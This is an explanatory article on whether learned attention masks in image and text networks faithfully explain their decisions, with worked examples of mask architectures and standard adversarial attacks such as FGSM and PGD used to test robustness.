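# Learned attention masks as explanations of neural networks, and their weakness under adversarial attack

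## Features, masks, explanations and adversarial examples

An attention mask is a set of numbers that a neural network computes from its input and multiplies into its own intermediate values, so that some parts of the input have more influence than others. Engineers first adopted masks to improve translation. A system that compresses a long sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers loses too much of it, and a mask lets the system draw on different words at different moments. Masks soon spread to image captioning and other work on images. A mask can also be drawn over the input as a heatmap, in which bright areas mark large numbers, and people can read this as an account of what the network relied on. Another hope is that masks improve security, since an attacker may have less to tamper with if the network gives little weight to the irrelevant parts of an image.

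### From an input to a class score

A classifier takes an input and returns one score per class. For a colour photograph, the input is a grid of pixels with three numbers each. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the first layer slides a small window of learned weights over this grid. At every position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the products. Each window produces a new grid, called a feature map. A layer has many windows, so each position ends up with a list of numbers, called its feature vector. The next layer processes these vectors in the same way. At the end, the network typically averages the vectors over all positions and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the average. Networks for text start with one vector per word and then combine the vectors of different words.

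Training sets a network's weights. A loss function measures how wrong the output is on a labelled example, and the gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number that could change. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step down those slopes. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and use the same calculation to change the input.

The receptive field of a feature is the part of the input that can affect it. After one layer with a 3-by-3 window, it is 3 by 3 pixels; a second such layer makes it 5 by 5, and a third 7 by 7. Layers that shrink the grid make it grow faster, and in a deep network it can cover the whole photograph. So a feature at a dog's ear may carry information about the ground behind the dog, even though a heatmap drawn from a deep layer would place it at the ear. Similarly, the vector at one word may depend on every other word in the sentence.

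Scores can be any number, positive or negative, and two standard functions bring them into a fixed range. The sigmoid works on one score at a time, and the softmax on a whole list:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sigmoid turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 into 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. The softmax turns them into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which sum to 1, so raising the first score lowers the other two outputs. Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which converts class scores into probabilities.

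### Gates and masks

A gate is a number that the network learns to compute from the input and uses to scale a feature. If the feature is $h$ and the gate is $g$, the next layer receives $g \cdot h$. Unlike an ordinary weight, which is fixed after training, a gate is recomputed for every input. The gate values for one input form the attention mask, or mask. When a softmax produces the mask, its entries are non-negative and sum to 1, and each entry is called an attention weight. Sigmoid gates have no fixed total, so they can all be near 1 or all be near 0.

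A soft mask scales each part by a graded value, while a hard mask either keeps the part or removes it entirely. The difference matters because a mask value of 0.05 weakens a feature without deleting it, and a later layer with a large weight can amplify it again. A value of 0 deletes the feature, but its neighbours may have overlapping receptive fields and carry much the same information.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

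A mask is part of the computation that produces the prediction, so changing the mask may change the output. An explanation read from such a part of the model is called built-in. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate calculation on a trained model and does not affect the model's output.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a well-known post-hoc method for images. It takes the gradient of one class score with respect to the feature maps of a late layer, averages the gradient over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part as a heatmap. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It greys out random sets of patches in the image, records the class probability for each altered image, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving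 the most weight to the samples closest to the original. The patches with the largest positive coefficients form the explanation.

Both methods approximate a nonlinear function with a linear one. In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019), Woods, Chen and Teuscher objected that such an approximation captures the relevant details only for the exact input, and that a minor change to the input can alter the explanation considerably. The choice of parts also limits what the methods can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches will explain the label.

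Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that built-in explanations have to pass the same tests as post-hoc ones, even though they involve no second model that could be wrong. They regarded inherent interpretability as a claim that needs to be verified. They cited attention as an example, because researchers had treated it as interpretable by design until experiments cast doubt on it.

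### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how correct the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Its 20 training photographs all had snow behind the wolves and none behind the huskies. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME heatmaps, which highlighted the background, three still trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

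Those heatmaps were faithful, and they were useful because they looked wrong. If a heatmap had instead covered the animal's face while the output still depended on the snow, it would have looked sensible but been unfaithful, and the students would have had what seemed like good reason to trust a broken classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar danger in court, where a judge reads a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

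People cannot establish that a heatmap is faithful by judging whether it looks reasonable, because they do not know how the model reached its answer. If they did, they would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it because they could recognize wrong answers from the highlighted punctuation, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

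Tests of faithfulness therefore have to intervene on the model or the input. One common test erases the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. Another uses a model simple enough that researchers know which inputs it relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation shorter than the model loses information and a critic will always find a counterexample. They consider it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

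### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter a model's output. The altered input is an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual formal definition. For an input $x$, a distance measure $D$ and a small budget $\epsilon$, the input $x'$ is adversarial if $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. This definition assumes that a change this small does not change the true class.

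For images the most common distance is the L-infinity norm, the largest absolute change to any single entry:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|$$

Under an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, an attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than $\epsilon$. Adversarial patch attacks deliberately ignore this limit and change a small area of the image by any amount. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers need not respect an L-infinity budget either, but they defend its use by arguing that a model that fails under so narrow a threat will almost certainly fail under a realistic one.

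*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input matter. The model's score is the weighted sum $w^\top x$. If an attacker shifts every entry of $x$ by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of entries and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect on the score therefore grows with $n$, even though no entry changes by more than $\epsilon$, however big the image is.

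In an invented example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, each weight has size 0.01, and $\epsilon = 0.007$. An attacker who chooses the direction of each shift can move the score by about 10.5, enough to take a sigmoid output from 0.007 to 0.996. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03, so trials with random noise are a poor guide to what such an attacker can do.

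### The fast gradient sign method and its repeated form

A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance it may be close to linear, and the gradient gives the slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\nabla_x L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker computes this gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, the method changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph. On a logistic regression, a linear score followed by a sigmoid, FGSM is the strongest possible attack that changes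 each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. One such model confused handwritten 3s and 7s in 1.6% of cases before an attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ and in 99% after it.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size $\alpha$, computes a fresh gradient at the new point, and steps again:

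$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the budget. For the L-infinity norm, it clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

Attack results are usually reported as robust accuracy, which is the accuracy on attacked inputs, and the fooling rate, which is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes under attack. The two need not add up to 100%, because an input the model already misclassified lowers robust accuracy even if the attack doesn't change its predicted label.

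### Why a single step is a weak test

A model's true robustness depends on the worst perturbation within the budget. No practical attack is certain to find that perturbation, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, and a weak attack leaves the bound too high. FGSM is one such attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as designed for speed rather than to find the smallest perturbation that works.

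Mądry and colleagues found a gap between FGSM and PGD even on a network they had trained to resist PGD. The network classified images from CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps, with the same perturbation budget for each attack. An evaluation with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

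The error can be far larger when the model has adapted to the attack. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that had been trained on examples from a close variant of FGSM. Its error rate under that single-step attack was 26.6%, against 69.6% for an undefended version. Two gradient steps raised the rate to 58.3%, and a random step followed by one gradient step raised it to 64.8%, so a random first step helped the attack more than following the gradient at the original image. Training had left the loss sharply curved around each image, so a straight-line estimate made there pointed in the wrong direction, even though harmful perturbations still existed nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking, a term unrelated to attention masks.

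The problem is especially relevant to gated networks because the sigmoid is almost flat when its output is near 0 or 1. The gradient at the original input therefore barely reflects the effect of opening a closed gate. A single-step attack may miss input changes that would open the gate, while an attack that recalculates the gradient after each step is more likely to find them.

Running an attack for more steps can expose a faulty evaluation, but it doesn't fix it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that the original evaluation of Sabre, a published defence, gave a higher robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. With the same budget and working gradients, 100 steps should reduce accuracy at least as much as one, so the reversal was a sign of a fault in the testing. Beyond a strong standard attack, Carlini and colleagues ask testers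 to assume that the attacker knows the whole defence and to design an attack specifically against it.

FGSM remains in use because it takes only about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the network. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still uses it as the main gradient-based test, but only as one part of a security assessment. This is a fair use, since a successful FGSM attack proves a weakness but a failed one proves very little.

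### Where explanation and attack meet

Woods and colleagues proposed using adversarial perturbations to test heatmaps. If a heatmap reliably marks what a decision depends on, an adversarial perturbation should mainly change the marked regions. They found that for Grad-CAM it often did not. This suggests that Grad-CAM heatmaps are unreliable but does not prove it, since an attacker can also add evidence for a new class in a part of the image that played no role in the original decision.

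Whether a mask shows what drove a network's output is a separate question from whether masking makes the output harder to subvert. A mask might correctly show the basis of every decision and still shift to the wrong region whenever an attacker slightly alters the pixels, and the output would change with it.

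## How a network computes a mask and multiplies by it

Networks differ in where they apply the mask and in how much information can bypass it, and both affect what a heatmap of the mask can show. *Learn to Pay Attention* (Jetley, Lord and colleagues, 2018) presents the simplest design, an image classifier whose class scores depend only on masked features.

### The module of Jetley and colleagues

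The researchers started from VGG, a convolutional network that condenses an image into a single global feature vector, $g$, and computes the class scores from it. The receptive field of $g$ covers the whole image. An earlier layer has a separate local vector for each of $n$ locations, $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$. The module combines the local vectors into a replacement for $g$.

It starts by computing a compatibility score $c_i$ for each location. Jetley and colleagues tried two formulas:

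$$c_i = \langle \ell_i, g \rangle \;\; \text{(dot product)} \qquad\qquad c_i = \langle u, \ell_i + g \rangle \;\; \text{(additive)}$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the products. It is large when the local vector points in a similar direction to the global one, and it also grows with the local vector's magnitude. In the additive formula, $u$ is a list of weights that the network learns in training and uses for every image. If $g$ and the local vectors have different numbers of entries, a learned linear map gives them the same number.

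A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, and the network uses these to average the local vectors:

$$a_i = \text{softmax}(c)_i \qquad\qquad g_a = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \, \ell_i$$

The classifier receives $g_a$ in place of $g$, so the local vectors can affect the class scores only through the mask. The network derives every class score from the same $g_a$, so all classes share one mask. Grad-CAM, by contrast, produces a separate heatmap for each class.

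Training needs only images with class labels, not labels for the object's location. Every step has a usable gradient, so the loss can adjust the scoring along with the rest of the network. A hard mask would prevent this, because an all-or-nothing choice of region has no useful gradient.

The module can also work at several layers at once. In the largest version, the 7th, 10th and 13th layers each have their own mask and average. The network either joins the averages into one vector for a single classifier or gives each average its own classifier and takes the mean of the probabilities. For a photograph of a climber, the mask at the lowest layer was brightest on the rock face, the middle one on the harness and equipment, and the highest on the central figure. Producing a single heatmap for such a network requires choosing one mask or combining them.

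### An example with three locations

Take an invented image with three locations and feature vectors of two entries each. The first entry responds to fur and the second to grass. The local vectors are $\ell_1 = (2, 0)$, $\ell_2 = (1, 1)$ and $\ell_3 = (0, 3)$, and the global vector is $g = (1, 0)$. The dot products are 2, 1 and 0, the same scores that illustrated the softmax earlier, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The masked average is

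$$g_a = 0.67\,(2, 0) + 0.24\,(1, 1) + 0.09\,(0, 3) \approx (1.58,\; 0.51)$$

A plain average of the three vectors would be (1, 1.33), which has more grass than fur. With the mask, the classifier receives mostly fur.

The third location has the smallest weight, yet it supplies 0.27 of the 0.51 in the grass entry, more than half. Its feature was three times as large as the second location's, so its contribution is still larger after multiplication by a smaller weight. The attention weight multiplies the feature, so a location's contribution depends on both.

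Each softmax weight also depends on the scores at other locations. If the third score rises from 0 to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first location loses more than a third of its weight although its own score has not changed. With a sigmoid, the first two gates would stay at 0.88 and 0.73, and only the third would rise, from 0.50 to 0.88. So an area in a softmax heatmap may be dim because the features there scored low, or only because features elsewhere scored higher.

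### What the global vector contributes

The reason for including $g$ is that a summary of the whole image should help the network pick out the relevant parts. In the additive formula, however, it cannot do so. The score splits into two terms:

$$\langle u, \ell_i + g \rangle = \langle u, \ell_i \rangle + \langle u, g \rangle$$

The second term is the same at every location, and adding the same number to every input of a softmax doesn't change its output. For example, scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. The mask therefore depends only on how well each local vector matches the fixed list $u$.

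Jetley and colleagues saw the effect when they computed the local vectors from one image, took the global vector from a different image of the same kind of object, and compared the resulting mask with the original. In the dot-product network, the weights rose at places related to the object in the second image. In the additive network, the mask did not change. The researchers attributed this to the global vectors often being a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than the local ones, but the formula gives the same mask whatever the size of the global vector.

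The small size may itself result from $g_a$ replacing $g$ at the classifier. In an additive network, $g$ then has no influence on the output, so the layers that exist only to compute it receive no gradient. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights with no gradient to counteract it would shrink toward zero.

The most accurate networks in the study used the additive formula. Their masks rate every location in every image by the same standard, which Jetley and colleagues describe as a general concept of "objectness". A bright area in such a mask means that the local features resemble those that were useful across the training set. The network compares these features with the rest of the image only through the receptive fields of the local vectors.

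### Attention gates in medical networks

Many medical networks use sigmoid gates. Oktay, Schlemper and colleagues (2018), in *Attention U-Net*, added them to U-Net, a network for segmentation, the task of labelling every point of an image. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the grid step by step and gathers context, and the second half enlarges it again. Skip connections carry fine detail straight from the first half to the second. The gates sit on these connections and multiply the features that pass through:

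$$q_i = \psi^\top \, \text{ReLU}\!\left(W_x^\top x_i + W_g^\top g_i + b_g\right) + b_\psi \qquad \alpha_i = \sigma(q_i) \qquad \hat{x}_i = \alpha_i \, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the fine-scale feature vector at location $i$, and $g_i$ is a vector from a coarser layer that describes the location's wider surroundings. The network learns $W_x$, $W_g$, $\psi$ and the offsets $b_g$ and $b_\psi$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes the effect of the context depend on the local features. The same patch of grey tissue can therefore receive a high gate in one part of the abdomen and a low gate in another. The context does not cancel out as it does in the additive formula of Jetley and colleagues.

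The sigmoid sets each gate independently of the others. Oktay and colleagues started training with every gate letting everything through. During 150 passes through the data, the open areas gradually shrank toward the organs. They preferred the sigmoid to the softmax because repeated use of the softmax made the output sparse, and because training converged better with the sigmoid.

Features at the bottom of the U, where the grid is coarsest, reach the second half without passing through a gate, and the earliest skip connections are also ungated. A region that looks black in the gate map can therefore still affect the segmentation through the coarse features.

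The multiplication affects training as well as prediction. By the product rule of calculus, a small change in a gated feature has two parts:

$$d(\alpha_i x_i) = \alpha_i \, dx_i + x_i \, d\alpha_i$$

The first part is small wherever the gate is nearly closed, because the gate value multiplies it. The second part, which comes from the change in the gate, is small there too, because the sigmoid is almost flat where its output is near 0. Errors in the background therefore do little to change the earlier layers. Where a gate is partly open, a change to the input can affect the output by altering the features or the mask.

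Schlemper, Oktay and colleagues (2018) adapted the gates to classification in *Attention Gated Networks*. Their network, AG-Sononet, identifies standard views in fetal ultrasound scans. It computes masks at two layers and uses each mask to take a weighted sum of that layer's features. The team found a softmax mask too sparse and too sensitive to local brightness, which is a problem in noisy ultrasound images. Instead, they subtracted the mask's lowest value from every value and divided the results by their sum. Values of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Locations still compete for a fixed total weight, but the weight is spread more evenly, and the location with the lowest value always gets zero.

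The classifier in AG-Sononet also receives a third vector, an unmasked average over the coarsest layer. The network could base a decision largely on this vector, and the two masks would look the same. Schlemper and colleagues trained the scales separately before joining them, partly so that each mask would learn something useful, but this does not show how much any one prediction depends on the masked vectors.

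### Multiplying by one plus the mask

Deep networks that apply many masks in a row face a further difficulty. If ten successive gates each have the value 0.5, a feature shrinks to about a thousandth of its size. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Attention Network for Image Classification*, reported an obvious loss of performance when they simply stacked masks. They solved the problem by adding 1 to each gate:

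$$H_{i,c} = (1 + M_{i,c}) \, F_{i,c}$$

Here $F_{i,c}$ is the feature at location $i$ in channel $c$, where a channel is one of a layer's feature maps. The gate $M_{i,c}$ comes from a side branch that shrinks the grid to gather context, enlarges it again and ends in a sigmoid. Each location and channel has its own gate value, and a high value for one gate doesn't force the others to be low.

The formula multiplies each feature by a number between 1 and 2, so a mask value of 0 now leaves the feature unchanged, and no mask value can remove it. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, writes the same operation as $M \cdot F + F$, which adds an unmasked copy of every feature to the masked one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that features can bypass the mask and that this weakens its ability to select.

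A heatmap of $M$ can exaggerate how strongly the mask favors some features over others. Gates of 0.88 and 0.50 differ by a factor of 1.76, but the multipliers they produce, 1.88 and 1.50, differ by a factor of only 1.25. Such differences can build up over many modules, but a heatmap of one mask does not show the total effect.

Wang and colleagues also compared three kinds of mask on CIFAR-10. A mask that could vary over both locations and channels gave an error of 5.52%. Normalizing across channels raised the error to 6.24%, and normalizing over locations, which kept only spatial information, raised it to 6.33%. The most accurate version is also the hardest to display, because it has a separate map for every channel. In their hot-air balloon example, one mask reduced low-level features for the blue of the sky, and another emphasized high-level features for the bottom of the balloon. Their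 best network had an error of 20.45% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

### Gates on channels and gates on places

Some designs give each channel a single gate for the whole image. In *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced a block that first averages each feature map $u_c$ over all locations to get one number $z_c$, and then passes the list of averages through two small layers:

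$$s = \sigma\!\left(W_2 \, \text{ReLU}(W_1 z)\right) \qquad\qquad \tilde{u}_c = s_c \, u_c$$

If channel 12 responds to fur, the block can strengthen or weaken fur everywhere in the image, but it cannot favour the fur in one corner. The resulting mask is a list of numbers with no positions, so nobody can lay it over the photograph. The designers chose the sigmoid specifically so that several channels could be strong together. In a residual network, whose blocks add their output to their input, the gate acts before the addition:

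$$\text{output} = x + s \cdot F(x)$$

The block's input $x$ therefore reaches the next block without passing through this gate. The design adds only about 0.26% to the computation of a standard 50-layer network, and it was the basis of the winning entry in the 2017 ImageNet classification competition.

Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, extended the idea with a second gate for locations. The channel gate uses the maximum of each feature map as well as its average. The spatial gate takes the average and the maximum over all channels at each location and slides a 7-by-7 window over the two resulting maps:

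$$M_c = \sigma\!\left(\text{MLP}(\text{Avg}(F)) + \text{MLP}(\text{Max}(F))\right) \qquad F' = M_c \cdot F$$

$$M_s = \sigma\!\left(f^{7 \times 7}[\text{Avg}(F');\, \text{Max}(F')]\right) \qquad F'' = M_s \cdot F'$$

The MLP is a pair of small layers applied, with the same weights, to both the average and the maximum. Neither gate normalizes its entries against one another. In residual networks, the skip connection again carries the block's input around both gates.

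The spatial gate is the only part of CBAM that can serve as a heatmap, and it accounts for little of the gain in accuracy. On ImageNet, the plain 50-layer network had an error of 24.56%. The channel gate alone lowered this to 22.80%, and adding the spatial gate lowered it to 22.66%. To show which image regions the trained network used, Woo and colleagues presented Grad-CAM heatmaps rather than the spatial masks the network had already computed.

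Both designs remain in use. *MCD-Net* (2026) uses CBAM to map moraines, the ridges of debris that glaciers leave behind, and *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) builds on the channel gate.

### Dot-product attention in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute their masks in much the same way as the dot-product form of Jetley and colleagues' module. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) describe the general scheme in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*. A network derives two vectors, a key and a value, from each feature vector, usually with two separate learned matrices. It compares another vector, the query, with every key to get scores, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the values. In Jetley and colleagues' module, the global vector is the query, and each local vector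 serves as both key and value.

In a transformer that reads text, every word supplies a query of its own, so every word has its own mask over the words of the text:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)} \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} \, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Vectors with more entries tend to give larger dot products, and large scores push nearly all the weight onto one word. With $d = 64$, dividing by $\sqrt{d} = 8$ turns raw scores of 16, 8 and 0 into 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first word would get more than 99.9% of the weight.

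The network multiplies the values by the weights, and for each query, raising one weight lowers the others. Since keys and values come from different matrices, a word's key can give it a high weight while its value contributes almost nothing. A residual connection also adds the vector already at position $i$ to the result, so a word's information reaches the next layer even if its attention weight is zero.

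Each transformer layer also runs several such calculations in parallel. These are called heads, and each has its own matrices. A model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer computes 144 weights for every pair of words. From the second layer on, the vector at a word's position contains information from other words, so a large weight on that position does not show which word the information came from.

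### How much the masks improved accuracy

Jetley and colleagues cited better accuracy as one sign that their masks picked out relevant regions. On CIFAR-100, the plain VGG network had an error of 30.62%, while a version with additive masks on two layers had an error of 23.19%. Adding a third mask lowered it to 22.97%. On CIFAR-10, two masks reduced the error from 7.77% to 5.23%.

The two networks differ in more than the mask, though. To make room for the module, the researchers added two convolutional layers and moved the first two shrinking steps to the end of the network, which gave the masked layers a finer grid. Extra layers and finer detail can improve accuracy without masking. The researchers report no run of the rebuilt network with the masks taken out, so how much of the 7.4-point gain came from masking is unknown. The closest available comparison is with an earlier masking method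 that they built into the same kind of enlarged VGG. It reached 24.35%, about 1.2 points worse than the new module.

Adding the attention module to a residual network raised the error by 0.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Jetley and colleagues suggested that the shortcuts in such networks may already do something similar by passing selected local features to later layers.

In a test on 200 species of birds, two masks cut the error from 34.64% to 26.80%. The researchers had cropped the photographs to the bird, so there was little background left to suppress. If masking helped, it probably did so by emphasizing parts of the bird. The masks at the 10th layer were brightest around the eye and beak, and those at the 13th were brightest on plumage and feet.

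The masked networks did better on unfamiliar kinds of images. The researchers used networks trained on CIFAR-10 to extract features from other image collections, then trained a linear classifier on those features. On Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 49.89% for the plain residual network to 68.11% for the masked one, although masking had made the same architecture worse on CIFAR-10. Part of the gain may come simply from giving the linear classifier more features, since the masked network joined features from two layers.

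Shugliashvili, Soselia and colleagues (2018) independently rebuilt the masked VGG networks in *Reproduction Report on "Learn To Pay Attention"*. Their error rates were 24.11% on CIFAR-100 with three masks and 6.16% on CIFAR-10 with two, both about a percentage point worse than the original. On photographs of house numbers, their error rate was 3.21%, slightly better than the original 3.52%. They had to start training at a much lower learning rate, 0.01 instead of 1 for the CIFAR sets. The accuracy of the masked networks therefore seems reproducible, but the report gives no results for an unmasked network, so it cannot separate the effect of the masks from that of the extra layers.

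Other groups ran better controls. Oktay and colleagues measured pancreas segmentations by the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the predicted and reference segmentations, divided by the sum of their volumes. The gates raised the score from 0.814 to 0.840 and made the network about 8% larger. A plain U-Net with over 60% more parameters than the gated one reached only 0.825, so size does not explain the gain. The gates made almost no difference for the spleen and kidneys, which are easier to see. In ultrasound, Schlemper and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as the networks grew. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.899 to 0.922 for their smallest network but only from 0.931 to 0.933 for the largest.

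Even in a well-controlled experiment, a gain shows only that the multiplication helped the network on average, not whether the bright areas in a particular mask were the basis of a particular decision. Jetley and colleagues also reported limited resistance to FGSM, but this result also concerns the network's output, not the mask.

### Overlap with object outlines

Jetley and colleagues tested the masks by comparing them with outlines of objects in the Object Discovery dataset, which has 300 photographs of aeroplanes, cars and horses. For each photograph, they multiplied the masks of the last two layers location by location, took the square root and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. They then converted this combined mask to black and white using Otsu's method, which finds the threshold that best separates dark values from bright ones.

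The Jaccard score measures how well this shape $A$ matches the true outline $B$:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a shape of 60 pixels and an object of 80 pixels share 40 pixels, they cover 100 in total, so the score is 40%. The table gives the scores for VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, next to their classification error. The network in the first row has no trained mask, and its heatmap comes from the classifier's weights. The last row gives the better score from two traditional saliency methods for each object. These methods look for regions that stand out in an image and don't use a trained classifier.

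| Source of the shape | CIFAR-10 error | Aeroplane | Car | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, heatmap from classifier weights | 9.87% | 10.10 | 19.81 | 29.55 |
| VGG with two masks | 5.23% | 34.98 | 28.96 | 29.29 |
| VGG with three masks | 6.34% | 48.07 | 61.19 | 40.95 |
| Best traditional saliency method | none | 51.84 | 55.22 | 47.02 |

The three-mask network did well for a network trained without outlines, and it had the highest score in the table for cars. But overlap measures plausibility, which is how closely the mask matches what a person would mark as the object. The score doesn't depend on how the network calculates its output, so the traditional methods could get the best scores for aeroplanes and horses without making any classification decision to explain.

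The most accurate network did not have the masks that best matched the objects. With three masks, the score for cars was more than twice as high as with two, but the network made more mistakes on CIFAR-10. Training the three-mask network on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 lowered its score for cars from 61.19 to 41.23.

A faithful explanation can also score low. The LIME heatmaps that showed the wolf classifier was relying on snow would have scored badly against an outline of the animal. Schlemper and colleagues found a less extreme case in their ultrasound data when they drew boxes around the bright parts of the masks and compared them with boxes drawn by experts. The average overlap was 0.73 for kidneys but only 0.31 for both the femur and the face in profile, and no profile box reached an overlap of 0.5. Yet a smaller version of the same network recognized both views very well, with F1 scores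 of 0.975 and 0.958.

Schlemper and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the scans are made. Frames taken just before the probe reaches the correct position count as background, but they already show part of the femur. Only some of the bone therefore distinguishes the correct view, and the mask may mark that part. They therefore added a second measure, which counts a box as correct if its overlap is at least half the best achieved for that view. Under this measure, the success rate for profiles rose from 0% to 80%. Their explanation is reasonable, but the new measure still only compares boxes. To test the explanation, they would have had to change the marked part of the scan and see whether the predicted view changed.

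## The argument that a mask explains a decision, premise by premise

Researchers usually make the case for reading a mask as an explanation in a sentence or two. Jetley and colleagues wrote that their network classifies an image using only a weighted combination of local features, to which each patch contributes in proportion to its compatibility score. Woods and colleagues, who distrusted most heatmaps, allowed that a mask "may be viewed as an explanation mechanism" because it shows which inputs the network weighted more heavily. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

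1. The output depends only on what the mask lets through.
2. A part with a larger weight has a larger influence on the output.
3. A masked feature stands for its own place in the input.
4. Someone who knows what the mask let through knows why the network gave its output.

The argument needs all four premises to conclude that the bright areas of the heatmap are the reason for the decision. Some designs come much closer to satisfying them than others.

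### Influence through the mask itself

A simple model shows how an input can affect the output even when its own gate is almost closed. Let the class score be a weighted sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its gate:

$$s(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, w_i x_i$$

The gates $m_i$ depend on the input, so a small change in one input $x_k$ affects the score in two ways:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_k} = m_k w_k + \sum_i \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_k}\, w_i x_i$$

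The first term is the effect through the masked feature, and it is small when the gate $m_k$ is nearly closed. The second term is the effect through the computation of the mask, since a change in $x_k$ can open or close the gates of other inputs. This term has no factor of $m_k$, so it need not be small when $m_k$ is nearly closed.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ with weight 5 and $x_2 = 0.5$ with weight 1. The gate on $x_2$ is fixed at 0.01, so a heatmap would show $x_2$ as almost black. The gate on $x_1$ is $\sigma(4x_2 - 2)$, which is 0.5 here. The class score is about 2.5, nearly all of it from $x_1$. If $x_2$ rises by 0.1, its own masked term adds only 0.001 to the score, but the gate on $x_1$ rises from 0.50 to 0.60, which adds almost 0.5.

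The size of the second term depends on the design. If each gate depends only on the features at its own location, a nearly closed sigmoid gate is also nearly flat, so both terms are small. A softmax behaves similarly, because the effect of one location's score on all the weights is proportional to that location's own weight. A slight change at a dark location then has little effect through either term, but a large change can still open the gate.

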